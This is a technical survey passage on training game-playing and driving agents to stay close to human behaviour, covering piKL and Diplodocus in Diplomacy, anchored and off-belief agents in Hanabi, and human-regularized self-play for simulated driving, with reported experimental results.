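where the sum runs over all actions. For each action, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability and the human one. It then averages these logarithms, giving more weight to actions the agent takes more often. The result is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose Austria can either support Turkey or attack it, and people in this position support 90% of the time. An agent that always supports has a divergence from human play of log(1/0.9) = 0.11. An agent that always attacks has a divergence of log(1/0.1) = 2.30, so its penalty is about twenty times as large.

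Player i then tries to maximise

u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D(π_i ‖ τ_i),

where u_i is the player's expected reward given everyone's policies. In Diplomacy this is the expected share of the final score, between 0 and 1. The number λ sets how much reward the agent will give up to stay close to the anchor. If λ is zero, the agent ignores the anchor. If λ is very large, it copies the anchor.

If the other players' policies are fixed, the best policy has a simple form. Let Q(a) be the expected reward of action a. Making an action slightly more probable changes the objective at a rate of Q(a) − λ log[π(a)/τ(a)], minus a constant that is the same for every action. At the optimum these rates must be equal, because otherwise the agent could gain by shifting probability from one action to another. Solving for π gives

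π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ),

where the sign ∝ means that the probabilities are proportional to the right-hand side and add up to one. The agent starts from the human probabilities and increases those of actions that earn more.

Suppose Austria expects a score of 0.5 if it supports Turkey and 0.6 if it attacks. The odds of support against attack are then 9 · exp(−0.1/λ). The 9 is the ratio of the human probabilities of the two actions (0.9 to 0.1), and the exponential accounts for the lower expected score from support.

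| λ | Odds of support against attack | Probability of support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 to 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 to 1 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004 to 1 | under 0.001 |

At λ = 1 the agent behaves almost exactly like a person. At λ = 0.1 it still usually supports Turkey, although attacking has a higher expected value. At λ = 0.01 it almost always attacks. The two actions are equally likely when the gain from attacking equals λ log 9, which here happens at λ ≈ 0.046.

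The anchor therefore means that the agent needs a larger gain to favour an action that people rarely take. With λ at 0.1, Austria becomes more likely to attack than to support once attacking gains it more than 0.22. This threshold rises slowly as attacks become rarer in human play. If people supported 99% of the time, it would be 0.46, only about twice as high, although attacks would be ten times rarer.

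### Planning for seven players at once

In a real game, the value of attacking Turkey depends on what Turkey and the other five players order, and they are planning too. piKL therefore computes policies for all seven players together. On each turn, a network trained on human games suggests up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player. The program then repeats the following steps many times:

1. Each player draws one set of orders from its current policy.
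2. A value network estimates what each player would have scored with each of its other options, given the orders that the others drew.
3. The program adds these estimates to the running averages and updates every player's policy.

In the notation of Bakhtin and colleagues, the policy on round t is

π^t(a) ∝ exp{ [Q^(t−1)(a) + λ log τ(a)] / (κ_(t−1) + λ) }.

Here Q^(t−1)(a) is the average reward that action a would have earned in the rounds so far. The number κ keeps the policy from settling too early and shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. Once κ is negligible, the rule becomes the formula τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) from the example. If λ is zero, the rule becomes hedge, an older algorithm for approximating equilibria.

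Jacob and colleagues prove that a larger λ puts a tighter limit on how far the resulting policies can be from the anchor. In two-player zero-sum games, these policies also approximate a Nash equilibrium, more closely when λ is smaller. The Nash guarantee doesn't extend to seven-player Diplomacy, where the evidence for piKL is experimental.

In those experiments, Jacob and colleagues measured prediction accuracy on 226 human games, and strength in 700 games per agent against six copies of the imitation agent. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted people about as well as the imitation agent did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it beat planning without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. The penalty can raise the score because it also applies to the other players in the agent's plans, so the agent plans for opponents who play more like people, as these opponents did.

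The benefit was smaller in games among a mixed pool of eight agents. Imitation alone scored 7.9% there, the same kind of planning without a penalty scored 31.3%, and piKL scored 32.9%. Most of the improvement over imitation therefore came from planning, and the penalty added a little.

### Expecting others to be more human than oneself

A single λ makes all modelled players equally attached to human habits. Bakhtin and colleagues replace it with a range of values in a method called distributional-lambda piKL, or DiL-piKL. Each value defines a type of player, and the higher the value, the more closely that type sticks to the anchor rather than pursuing its own score. In every round of planning, each player draws a type at random and follows the update rule for that type.

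When it plays, Diplodocus assumes that each player's λ is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001. It chooses its own orders with λ at 0.0001. But on the first turn it uses higher values for everyone, including itself, so that its openings are more varied and more like human openings.

Suppose, for example, that attacking earns Austria only 0.01 more than supporting, and that people still support 90% of the time. The four types would support with probabilities of 0.89, 0.77, 0.0004 and practically zero. Diplodocus would therefore expect another player in Austria's position to support about 41% of the time, but it would attack if it were playing Austria itself.

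Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons for this asymmetry. First, to do well among people, an agent should play closer to a best response to them than to an imitation of them. Second, the other players don't know the agent's type. When the agent plans, it assumes they treat it as a random member of the population, and so expect it to behave more like a person than it will. Diplodocus can therefore benefit from trust that its own choices don't justify.

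With two separate values of λ, several older methods also become special cases. If both values are very large, the agent is a behavioural clone. If both are zero, it looks for an ordinary equilibrium. If the others' λ is very large and the agent's own is zero, it plays a best response to a clone, as Carroll and colleagues' agent did in Overcooked. Diplodocus uses values between these extremes.

### Training Diplodocus

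Bakhtin and colleagues trained Diplodocus with much the same self-play loop as DORA, but chose moves with DiL-piKL. They started with networks trained to imitate human play and kept the anchor fixed. The simulated players used a mixture of high and low values of λ, so the training games included both human-like moves and more calculated ones. The value network learned to evaluate positions on the assumption that this mix of play would continue.

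That network was essential. Planning with DiL-piKL was little or no better than planning without an anchor when the networks were trained only on human games, but much better when they were trained by self-play under DiL-piKL. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that a network trained only on imitation is poor at evaluating positions that require accurate play, because the imitation blunders too often in them.

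Diplodocus has two versions. The simulated players had a λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 for Diplodocus-Low, and 0.01 or 0.1 for Diplodocus-High. Diplodocus-High became much stronger during training and still predicted human moves well. Agents trained without an anchor predicted them less and less accurately.

Bakhtin and colleagues then tested both versions in seven-player games, drawing the players at random from a population of programs. Diplodocus-Low averaged 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%. The closest comparison, an agent with the same type of network that also started from imitation but trained without the anchor, scored 15%. A variant that kept using the original imitation to suggest moves during training scored 20%. However, the population may have suited Diplodocus. Five of its eight standard members also planned with DiL-piKL, so Diplodocus often played against the kind of player it had trained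 with.

### The tournament with people

The tournament consisted of 200 games, each with one agent and six people. Bakhtin and colleagues recruited players ranging from beginner to expert through Diplomacy mailing lists and a Diplomacy website. Everyone was anonymous, and the players knew that each game included an agent but not which player it was. They received an hourly wage instead of prizes, which reduced the temptation to collude.

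Four agents played 50 games each: DORA, BRBot and the two versions of Diplodocus. BRBot was trained as a best response to a behavioural clone. The table gives their average scores with one standard error. The ranking covers the 43 participants, human and artificial, who played at least five games. It uses Elo ratings, which adjust for opponents' strength and the power each participant played.

| Agent | Among programs | Among people | Rank among people |
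|---|---|---|---|
| **Diplodocus-High** | 28% ± 1% | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| **Diplodocus-Low** | 29% ± 1% | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| **BRBot** | 18% ± 1% | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| **DORA** | 13% ± 1% | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Both versions of Diplodocus averaged a higher score than every person who played more than two games. The best of these people averaged 25% over 13 games, with a standard error of 6 percentage points, so we can't tell from the tournament whether Diplodocus is better than the strongest humans. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude only that it plays at least at expert level among these players.

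The results show a clearer advantage for Diplodocus over DORA than over BRBot. Against people, Diplodocus-High scored 14 points more than DORA, nearly three times the standard error of the difference, but only 4 points more than BRBot, less than one standard error. In games among programs, its lead over BRBot was 10 points, far outside the margin of error, but that population may have suited Diplodocus. BRBot, a best response to a clone of human play, might therefore do nearly as well as Diplodocus against people.

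DORA's 13% is close to an equal share, so it wasn't helpless against people despite its unfamiliar conventions. The gap between DORA and Diplodocus doesn't measure the effect of the anchor alone, because Diplodocus also started from networks trained on human games. The agent that started from imitation but trained without an anchor would have made a fairer comparison, but it did not take part.

The contractor who ran the tournament also mistakenly ended some of roughly the first 80 games too early, so too many of them finished between 1909 and 1911. Each game was supposed to end at random, with a 20% chance at the start of each year from 1909 to 1912 and 40% from 1913. A player who has just betrayed a neighbour benefits if the game stops before the neighbour can respond. The agents had also trained for the intended game lengths, so the mistake could have raised or lowered their scores.

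### Norms or frequencies?

When people support a neighbour 90% of the time, they may be repaying a favour, or they may think support is the better move. The anchor assigns support a probability of 0.9 in both cases. An agent that stays close to the anchor avoids breaking a norm if people are repaying a favour, but repeats their mistake if they wrongly think support is the better move.

The anchor can still learn some reciprocity, because its probabilities depend on the previous board and the previous orders as well as the current board. If people usually support a neighbour who has just supported them, it can learn to do the same. But if Turkey withdrew from the Austrian border two years ago and Austria has relied on this ever since, the anchor's input includes the empty border but not the withdrawal. An old betrayal may leave even less trace on the board.

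High prediction accuracy doesn't show that a model has learned even recent favours, since DipNet was almost as accurate without the previous turn's orders.

A penalty also differs from a promise, which people value because it should hold even when breaking it would bring a gain. An anchored agent departs from human habits once the gain is large enough, and in Diplodocus that threshold is very low. With λ at 0.0001, a gain of 0.0002 outweighs a habit that people follow 90% of the time, and a gain of 0.0007 outweighs one they follow 99.9% of the time. These gains are under a tenth of a percentage point of the final score, so the anchor has little effect on the agent's own decisions except when its options are almost equal in value.

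If Diplodocus stays loyal to a neighbour, it must be mainly because it expects betrayal to leave it worse off. It could learn this in self-play, where many of its simulated neighbours stay close to human habits. If they retaliate after a betrayal, the value network learns that betrayal leads to worse positions. Diplodocus plans only one turn ahead, so only that network can account for later retaliation. The simulated neighbours may forgive sooner than people do, since they see only the latest orders. Experts who reviewed the tournament games disagreed about how well Diplodocus cooperated. A more direct test would put it in the same position after different histories and check whether it treats a loyal neighbour differently from a treacherous one.

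### Later agents and their human data

The anchor for Diplodocus came from about 46,000 online games, including games with messages. Bakhtin and colleagues used only the moves of players rated in the top half. Few games have archives of this size, and researchers have since tried both to reuse such data and to develop methods that need less of it.

Cicero, an agent for full-press Diplomacy, also used a form of piKL. *DipLLM* uses piKL to produce training data for a language model. DipNet, the early imitation agent, played games and served as the anchor while piKL computed improved policies for the positions that arose. The language model was then fine-tuned to reproduce those policies. In no-press games among five agents, the fine-tuned model scored 23.0% and Cicero scored 20.8%, with neither planning during play. Fine-tuning used an estimated 1.5% as much game data as Cicero needed. All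 the opponents were programs, however, and the language model could have learned any human norms only through DipNet's imitation of human play.

Researchers have also applied the method to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and exchange a limited number of hints. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, used the anchor in three ways. They first used piKL with several values of λ to simulate partners of different skill. They then trained an agent to respond well to these partners, with a penalty for moves that people rarely make. During play, the agent planned its moves while staying close to what it had learned.

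The penalty in the middle step addresses a weakness of best responses. A clone's reactions to moves that people never make are more or less arbitrary, and an agent that trains with the clone may learn to exploit them. Hu and colleagues suspected that an agent they trained without a penalty had done this. It averaged 23.2 points out of 25 with the clone, while two copies of the clone averaged only 19.7.

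In a test, 56 people of varied skill each played one game with each agent and one with a human expert. The anchored agent averaged 17.2 points and the plain best response 16.7, a difference well within the margin of error. The human experts averaged 14.5. But expert participants did best with other experts, averaging 23.1 points with them and 19.3 with the anchored agent.

In a second test, experts played repeatedly with the two agents, averaging 22.2 points with the anchored one and 21.2 with the other. The difference was again not statistically significant (p = 0.097). As in the Diplomacy tournament, anchoring looks somewhat better than a plain best response to a clone, but tests with people haven't established that it is.

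The Hanabi clone needed about 240,000 human games, and Hu and colleagues call this need for data the method's main limitation. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, responded with a benchmark that favours agents that need less data. They built simulated human partners from almost 148,000 games, using anchored self-play, and host them on their own servers. Other researchers get only 3,079 games to train agents that must cooperate with these partners. The benchmark also includes a separate, optional test of how well an agent predicts human moves, since an agent can play well with people without predicting them accurately.

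The source of the data matters as well as the amount, because an anchor reflects the habits of the people in its data, who may differ from the people the agent will play with. All of Dizdarević and colleagues' games come from a website whose players follow a shared set of strategies called the H-group conventions. Hu and colleagues took theirs from a different website with a more varied and generally weaker group of players, and they suggest this is one reason their agents did less well with experts.

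### Driving with half an hour of human data

Simulated driving appears to need far less data. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained an anchor on 30 minutes of recorded driving, or about 18,000 actions. They then trained cars by self-play, rewarding them only for reaching a destination and penalizing them for departing from the anchor. They measured the divergence in the opposite direction from piKL, as D(τ ‖ π), which mainly penalizes an agent for neglecting what people often do, while piKL's version mainly penalizes it for doing what people rarely do. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form of the penalty made little difference in their own work.

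Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested each agent by letting it control one car while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. In scenes that the agents hadn't seen in training, the results were:

| Agent | Reached its destination | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Imitation only** | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| **Self-play only** | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| **Self-play with anchor** | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |

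Anchoring the agent to an imitation policy almost halved its collisions compared with ordinary self-play. The agent also left the road about half as often as the imitation policy did.

A better anchor can make the driving more realistic. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a large model of human traffic as the anchor. That model sees the whole scene, while each simulated car sees only its surroundings. On a standard measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles recordings, ordinary self-play scored 0.710, an agent with a penalty like Cornelisse and Vinitsky's scored 0.716, and the *SPACeR* agent scored 0.741. The large model itself scored 0.766 but ran about ten times more slowly.

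In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much data the anchor needs. They combined different amounts of recorded driving with about 63 years of simulated experience and counted the collisions the agent caused when driving among recorded vehicles.

| Human data | Trips with a collision the agent caused |
|---|---|
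| None | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% |

Almost all of the benefit came from the first 30 minutes of data, which raised the realism score from 0.680 to 0.725. More data did not improve the score further. The anchored cars drove more slowly and kept a greater distance from others. The collisions they caused were also less severe, with 2% occurring above the speed at which the risk of serious injury rises sharply, compared with 23% for ordinary self-play.

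The overall success rate hardly changed, however. Cars reached their destination without colliding or leaving the road in 96.7% of trips without human data and 96.8% with 30 minutes of it. The anchored cars hit other vehicles less often but left the road more often, in 1.4% of trips instead of 0.6%. Cornelisse and colleagues say they don't fully understand how the anchor improves driving, or how much its quality matters.

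Driving may need so little data because the same few conventions, such as keeping to a lane and leaving a gap, come up every second. In Diplomacy, a particular combination of favour, threat and temptation may appear only a handful of times in thousands of games. The driving data may also not be entirely human. Both of Cornelisse's studies took their demonstrations from the vehicle that recorded each scene, because its path is the most accurate. That vehicle was autonomous, and a person may not always have been driving it.

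The tests with recorded traffic also leave out reciprocity. A recorded driver follows the same path whatever the agent does, so it cannot respond by giving way, taking offence or returning a courtesy. An agent can do well in these tests by behaving as people expect, without having to deal with their response.

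## Signals sent through moves

In no-press Diplomacy, players can show their intentions only through their orders. An order works as a signal if it changes what other players believe about the sender. How much it changes their beliefs depends on how often players with different intentions would give the same order, which depends on what they would sacrifice by giving it. Three experts reviewed how well Diplodocus and other agents signalled, but they often disagreed. Hanabi gives firmer measurements of signalling. Its players all want the same result, so they only have to understand each other.

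### Costly and costless signals

A signal is costless if the sender gives up nothing by sending it, and costly otherwise. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) compares the two in a small game. Alice can see whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. They share 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal to Bob with a light for free, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that he sees the pet himself. She can also end the game, which earns 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess, which earns half a point.

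The light is the better choice if both players know that "on" means dog. If they have never agreed on this, Bob learns nothing from the light. Removing the barrier earns 10 − 5 = 5 points with any sensible partner, because Bob needs no convention to recognise a dog.

Because Alice and Bob share a score, Bob has no reason to doubt her honesty. Diplomacy players have to judge whether a neighbour is honest without being able to observe the neighbour's intentions directly. A signal that puts its sender at a disadvantage can be believable here, but only if the disadvantage is greater for a hostile sender than for a friendly one.

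Suppose Austria gains 3 if Turkey believes it is friendly. If Austria loses nothing by supporting Turkey, it will do so whether it is friendly or hostile. The same is true if it loses 2 in both cases, since it still gains 1 overall. But suppose a friendly Austria loses 1 by giving support, because its army had little else to do, and a hostile Austria loses 4, because its army would otherwise have attacked Turkey. Then only a friendly Austria gains by giving support, so Turkey can believe the signal.

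### How much a friendly move reveals

Real players are less predictable than this, so a support order usually shifts the odds without settling the question. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Let F mean that Austria is friendly, H that it is hostile, and S that it gives support. Then

P(F | S) = P(S | F) P(F) / [P(S | F) P(F) + P(S | H) P(H)].

If Turkey starts with even odds that another player is friendly, and 80% of friendly players and 20% of hostile ones would give support, then seeing support raises the probability that the player is friendly to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. The table shows this case and three others, all starting from even odds.

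| Friendly players who support | Hostile players who support | Chance of friendliness after support | After no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

The third column depends only on the ratio between the first two. If both kinds of player give support equally often, the order is not evidence of Austria's intentions, however generous it looks. A rare gesture can be strong evidence if hostile players almost never make it, but its absence is then only weak evidence.

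The starting odds matter too. If Austria attacked Turkey last year, Turkey may think there is only a 20% chance that Austria is friendly now. If Austria then supports Turkey, and friendly players give such support four times as often as hostile ones, the chance rises to only 50%.

### Support orders and builds

A support order uses up a unit's turn. This may be a sacrifice for a unit at the front, but a unit in the rear with nothing to attack or defend can support a neighbour without giving anything up. Players can also support a unit that is staying where it is, which is easier than supporting an attack because they don't have to guess where the unit will go.

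Players also signal through the units they build. A power that has gained supply centres can add units in its home centres at the end of the year, and its choices show where it may want to fight. If Russia builds a fleet in Sevastopol, the fleet's first move can only be to the Black Sea, Rumania or Armenia, so Turkey has reason to worry. An army in Moscow would reveal less about Russia's plans. A build can be a costly signal because the player may have to keep the unit for years, and a fleet in the Black Sea is little use against Germany.

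### Three experts review the agents

Bakhtin and colleagues kept the players in their tournament anonymous, so people couldn't use their knowledge of an opponent's style to decide whom to trust. To learn how the agents' styles looked to people, they asked three Diplomacy experts to each review seven games from each of four agents, one game per power. The experts did not know which agent was which, and no two of them saw the same game. They described each agent's ability to cooperate as follows.

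| Agent | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DORA** | Makes efforts but misjudges people | Poor | Middling to poor |
| **BRBot** | Able to signal, but overdoes it | Poor | Poor |
| **Diplodocus-High** | Low | Very strong in one game, self-defeating in others | Good |
| **Diplodocus-Low** | Pretty good | Poor | Good |

BRBot, the best response to a clone of human play, signalled constantly. Expert 1 admired its decision, as Russia, to move an army from Warsaw back to Moscow in autumn 1901. The expert didn't explain why, but withdrawing would lose time for a Russia that planned to attack Austria or Germany, since an army can enter their territory directly from Warsaw but not from Moscow. At other times BRBot was absurdly generous. As Turkey, it supported another power's attempt to land an army in Smyrna, one of Turkey's own home centres.

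The larger problem was that BRBot made friendly moves towards every other power (third row of the first table), which Expert 1 called "equivalent to not indicating anything at all". Everyone sees the orders after each turn, so a neighbour can notice that BRBot supports that neighbour's rivals too. BRBot also attacked its supposed friends when it had the chance.

BRBot's training may explain this behaviour. People who give support often intend to cooperate, so a clone of human play may learn to respond favourably to support. A person would stop trusting BRBot after a few empty gestures, but the clone stayed fixed throughout BRBot's training, however often BRBot exploited it. Bakhtin and colleagues did not test this explanation. Despite its empty signals, BRBot scored well above an equal share in the tournament.

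DORA, which was trained without human games, gave some support orders that Expert 1 thought were good signals. However, it seemed to predict human play poorly. In one game as Turkey, it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack. Expert 3 found a few good supports among many bad ones.

Expert 3 thought Diplodocus-Low signalled alliances "in very human ways". It built units that made its intentions clear, supported its allies' attacks where that made sense and otherwise supported their defence. Expert 1 liked it best of the four as a partner but noticed that it seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, sometimes abandoning one before benefiting from it. This fits its one-turn planning, which doesn't commit it to last year's ally.

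Expert 2 saw almost the opposite in Diplodocus-Low, which failed to give support when it would have helped and gave plenty of meaningless support. For example, as Germany in 1901, it supported an English move into the Skagerrak, a stretch of sea next to Denmark. Expert 2 called the agent "very weak" overall, while Expert 1 called it "exceptional".

The experts also disagreed about Diplodocus-High. Expert 1 wanted it least as a partner, while Expert 2 chose it as the best one. Expert 3 said it used support as a signal much as people do, but often kept offering an alliance to a player who was attacking it.

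Some of this disagreement may come from the games, since each expert saw an agent play each power only once. The criticism of BRBot is more reliable, because all three experts complained about pointless support orders in different sets of games. All three also chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to work with. But they judged only how the signals looked to them. Testing whether the signals worked would require checking whether the neighbours who received them became less likely to attack.

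### What a hint means in Hanabi

Hanabi players share one score, so they have no reason to deceive each other. They build five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. Every card on a stack earns a point, for a maximum of 25. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards that only the partner can see.

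On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint points out every card of one colour or one number in the partner's hand and uses one of eight shared tokens. The team recovers a token by discarding a card or completing a stack. It loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit, and normally scores zero if it loses all three. The limited supply of tokens gives players a reason to convey more with each hint than its literal meaning, but it has nothing to do with whether hints are honest.

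Suppose the stacks are empty and Ann tells Ben that one of his cards is green. Three of the ten green cards are 1s, so if Ben ignores the other cards he can see, the card has a 30% chance of being playable, and playing it would be reckless. But *Off-Belief Learning* describes a convention in which players name a card's colour only if the card is playable. If Ann and Ben share this convention, Ben knows that his card is a green 1 and can play it.

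Bayes' rule covers the cases in between. If Ann is four times as likely to point out a green card when it is playable as when it is not, her hint raises the odds that it is playable from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of 63%. Conventions can also build on one another. If Ben leaves a card unplayed after Ann has marked it as playable, Ann may infer that he has something more urgent to do.

Players on the website hanab.live share the H-group conventions, which Dizdarević and colleagues describe as a collection of techniques that people learn, combine and adapt to their level of skill. An agent that joins these players must therefore handle several styles.

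Agents trained by self-play invent their own codes. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, reports that learning agents from different training runs scored barely above zero when paired. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) found a pair in which one agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second".

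### Other-play

Hu and colleagues developed other-play to prevent codes like this. They give the example of two strangers who must each choose one of ten levers and earn points only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. The strangers cannot tell the nine better levers apart, so if both try for 1 point, they match one time in nine and average 0.11. The tenth lever stands out, so both can choose it and earn 0.9 every time. Self-play misses this solution because two agents that train together can settle on one of the better levers.

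Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected score when the players follow strategies π₁ and π₂. Self-play looks for the pair with the highest J. Other-play instead maximises

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged, and E_φ is the average over all such relabellings. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers. A plan to pull the third lever then succeeds only one time in nine, while a plan to pull the 0.9 lever always succeeds.

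In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, so φ is one of the 120 ways to shuffle them. If an agent uses "blue" to mean "discard your first card", its partner may see the same hint as "red", and the code fails. The numbers are not interchangeable, because a 1 must be played before a 2, so codes based on numbers can still work.

Twelve agents trained by self-play averaged about 24 points with copies of themselves but only 2.5 with each other. Other-play raised their average with each other to 15.3. Training the agents to predict which of their own cards were playable raised it to 17.7, and using both methods raised it to 22.1. Some private codes remained, because other-play can't rule out a code that treats every colour alike. One agent used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

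Other-play also assumes that the partner was designed in the same way. Hu and colleagues prove that if two designers share no labels for the parts of a game, they can do no better than both using other-play. Human players have not agreed to use it, and they bring conventions learned elsewhere.

### Off-belief learning

The method in *Off-Belief Learning* removes all inference from hints, then restores it one step at a time. When Ben hears "green", he would normally ask which cards would have led Ann to say it. An off-belief agent instead interprets all past moves as if a fixed policy, π₀, had chosen them. If π₀ chooses moves at random, it is as likely to point out an unplayable green card as a playable one, so by Bayes' rule the hint reveals only that the card is green.

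The agent still plans for a competent partner. For each action a after a history of play h, it estimates the value

Q(a | h) is the expected final score if all past moves came from π₀, the agent now chooses a, and everyone follows the new policy π₁ afterwards.

The new policy, π₁, then favours the actions with the highest values. An agent that also expected random moves in the future would have no reason to inform its partner. In the game with the hidden pet, such an agent takes 1 point and quits. The off-belief agent removes the barrier and earns 5 points. Agents trained by self-play use the light and earn or lose 10, depending on whether they happened to learn the same code.

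Off-belief learning also has only one solution for a given π₀. In self-play, the meaning of a hint and the way players use it depend on each other, so training can settle on many different codes. Off-belief learning fixes the interpretation of past moves in advance, which determines the best policy for the last turn, then the turn before it, and so on back to the start. Two designers who run the method separately should therefore get the same policy, apart from training errors.

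Hu and colleagues bring inference back by repeating the process with the first policy as the new π₀. The resulting level-2 agent assumes its partner shares useful facts. If the partner passes up an attractive move, the agent infers that the partner probably knows a reason not to make it. Hu and colleagues repeat the step for levels 3 and 4. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi, including scores with a clone of human players.

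| Agent | With itself | With separately trained agents of its kind | With a human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| **Other-play** | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| **Off-belief, level 1** | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| **Off-belief, level 2** | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| **Off-belief, level 4** | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents had different network designs, so their row isn't exactly comparable. Still, the level-1 agent shows that a team can earn almost 21 points without any conventions. It knew both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards it played. Higher-level agents play more cards based on what their partner's behaviour implies, and the level-4 agent comes closest to the human clone in this respect.

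Conventions return at the higher levels, but they are nearly the same in every training run, and they suit some partners better than others. The average score rose from 18.7 at level 2 to 21.8 at level 4 with a partner that signals mainly by colour, but fell from 16.0 to 14.5 with one that signals mainly by number.

This guarantee of a single solution doesn't carry over directly to Diplomacy, where players move simultaneously. When Austria and Turkey decide which of them will attack Rumania, neither can see the other's order. Hu and colleagues show that in a coordination game with one simultaneous turn, off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can settle on either equilibrium. They suggest treating the players as if they moved one after another, though the order chosen can change the result. They leave games with conflicting interests to future work. In such games, a level-1 agent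 would infer nothing from a neighbour's support, so it could not use that support to tell friends from enemies.

### Scores and preferences with human partners

Hu and colleagues tested other-play with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They used each shuffled deck in two games, one with each agent, played by different people. Teams averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three (p = 0.004).

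Teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% of games with the self-play agent. Those games would have scored zero under the normal rule, but teams kept their points in this test. The self-play agent had averaged about 21 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so agents can play well with each other and still confuse people.

Human scores are an unreliable benchmark for these results. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 for pairs of people on hanab.live, but the two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released from the same website average 23.4. None of these 1,858 games scored below 13, so the set apparently leaves out lost games. *The Hanabi Challenge* notes that people often abandon a game once a perfect score is no longer possible,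 which biases the records.

A high score doesn't guarantee that people will like an agent either. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 241 people each played four games with one agent and four with another, with the first game with each treated as practice. The eight agents included one that moved at random, two that followed handwritten rules, an other-play agent and three levels of off-belief learning. Participants rated each agent on teamwork, trust, predictability and how well they and the agent understood each other.

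People gave the off-belief agents some of the highest ratings. An earlier experiment by the same group had left open whether people could prefer any trained agent to a rule-based one. People rated the other-play agent only about as highly as one of the rule-based agents, although it had the highest average score when the researchers paired it with many other kinds of AI agent. Excluding the random agent, this average score did not correlate significantly with people's ratings (r = 0.05).

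Even the score people achieved with an agent predicted their ratings only weakly (r = 0.20), although participants earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score. The variety of an agent's actions predicted ratings somewhat better (r = 0.30). However, the measures taken from games among AI agents have just one value per agent, so these correlations compare only seven agents once the random agent is excluded. They can't show which feature of an agent people were responding to.

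Participants could also press a button when a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the presses that followed a card the agent played, the agent had enough information to know the card wouldn't fit. In 13% of the presses that followed a discard, the agent could have known the card was playable. Siu and colleagues conclude that agents should avoid moves that look irrational to people, even when the moves have a longer-term purpose. Such a move may be a signal under the agent's own conventions, but it looks like a mistake to a person who doesn't know them.

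### Learning the meaning of hints from people

Other-play and off-belief learning try to avoid arbitrary conventions, whereas anchored agents learn human conventions from recorded games. Jacob and colleagues found that in Hanabi, an agent that planned while staying close to a model trained to imitate people predicted human moves at least as well as that model did and played much better.

The anchored agent that Hu and colleagues built in 2022 trained with simulated people produced in this way. When playing with copies of themselves, these simulated players averaged between 21.8 and 22.7 points, depending on how closely they stuck to human play. Copies of the clone averaged two to three points less. The agent could therefore practise with partners that used human conventions but made fewer blunders. It kept planning during play because a network can choose disastrous moves in situations that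 were missing from its training, and simulating a few moves often reveals the disaster.

People of varied skill scored higher with this agent as a partner than with human experts. Siu and colleagues could not include it in their study because the model wasn't public, so we don't know whether people would prefer it to an off-belief agent.

Dizdarević and colleagues' benchmark, the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, compares these approaches by pairing them with the same simulated human partners. Anchored self-play made these partners much more reliable than the clones they started from. The two-player clones lost all their lives in 11% to 18% of games with copies of themselves, and the improved versions did so in at most 0.1%. The improved partners still gave hints about as often as people do and knew roughly as much about the cards they played. They were slightly worse than the clones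 at predicting individual human moves, with an accuracy of 63% in two-player games.

The table shows how other agents scored with these partners. Agents that learned from human games had only the small public set of 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games.

| Agent | Human games in training | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Off-belief, level 4** | No | 21.04 | – |
| **Best response to a clone** | Yes | 19.41 | 11.89 |
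| **Fictitious co-play** | No | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| **Other-play** | No | 13.91 | 12.87 |
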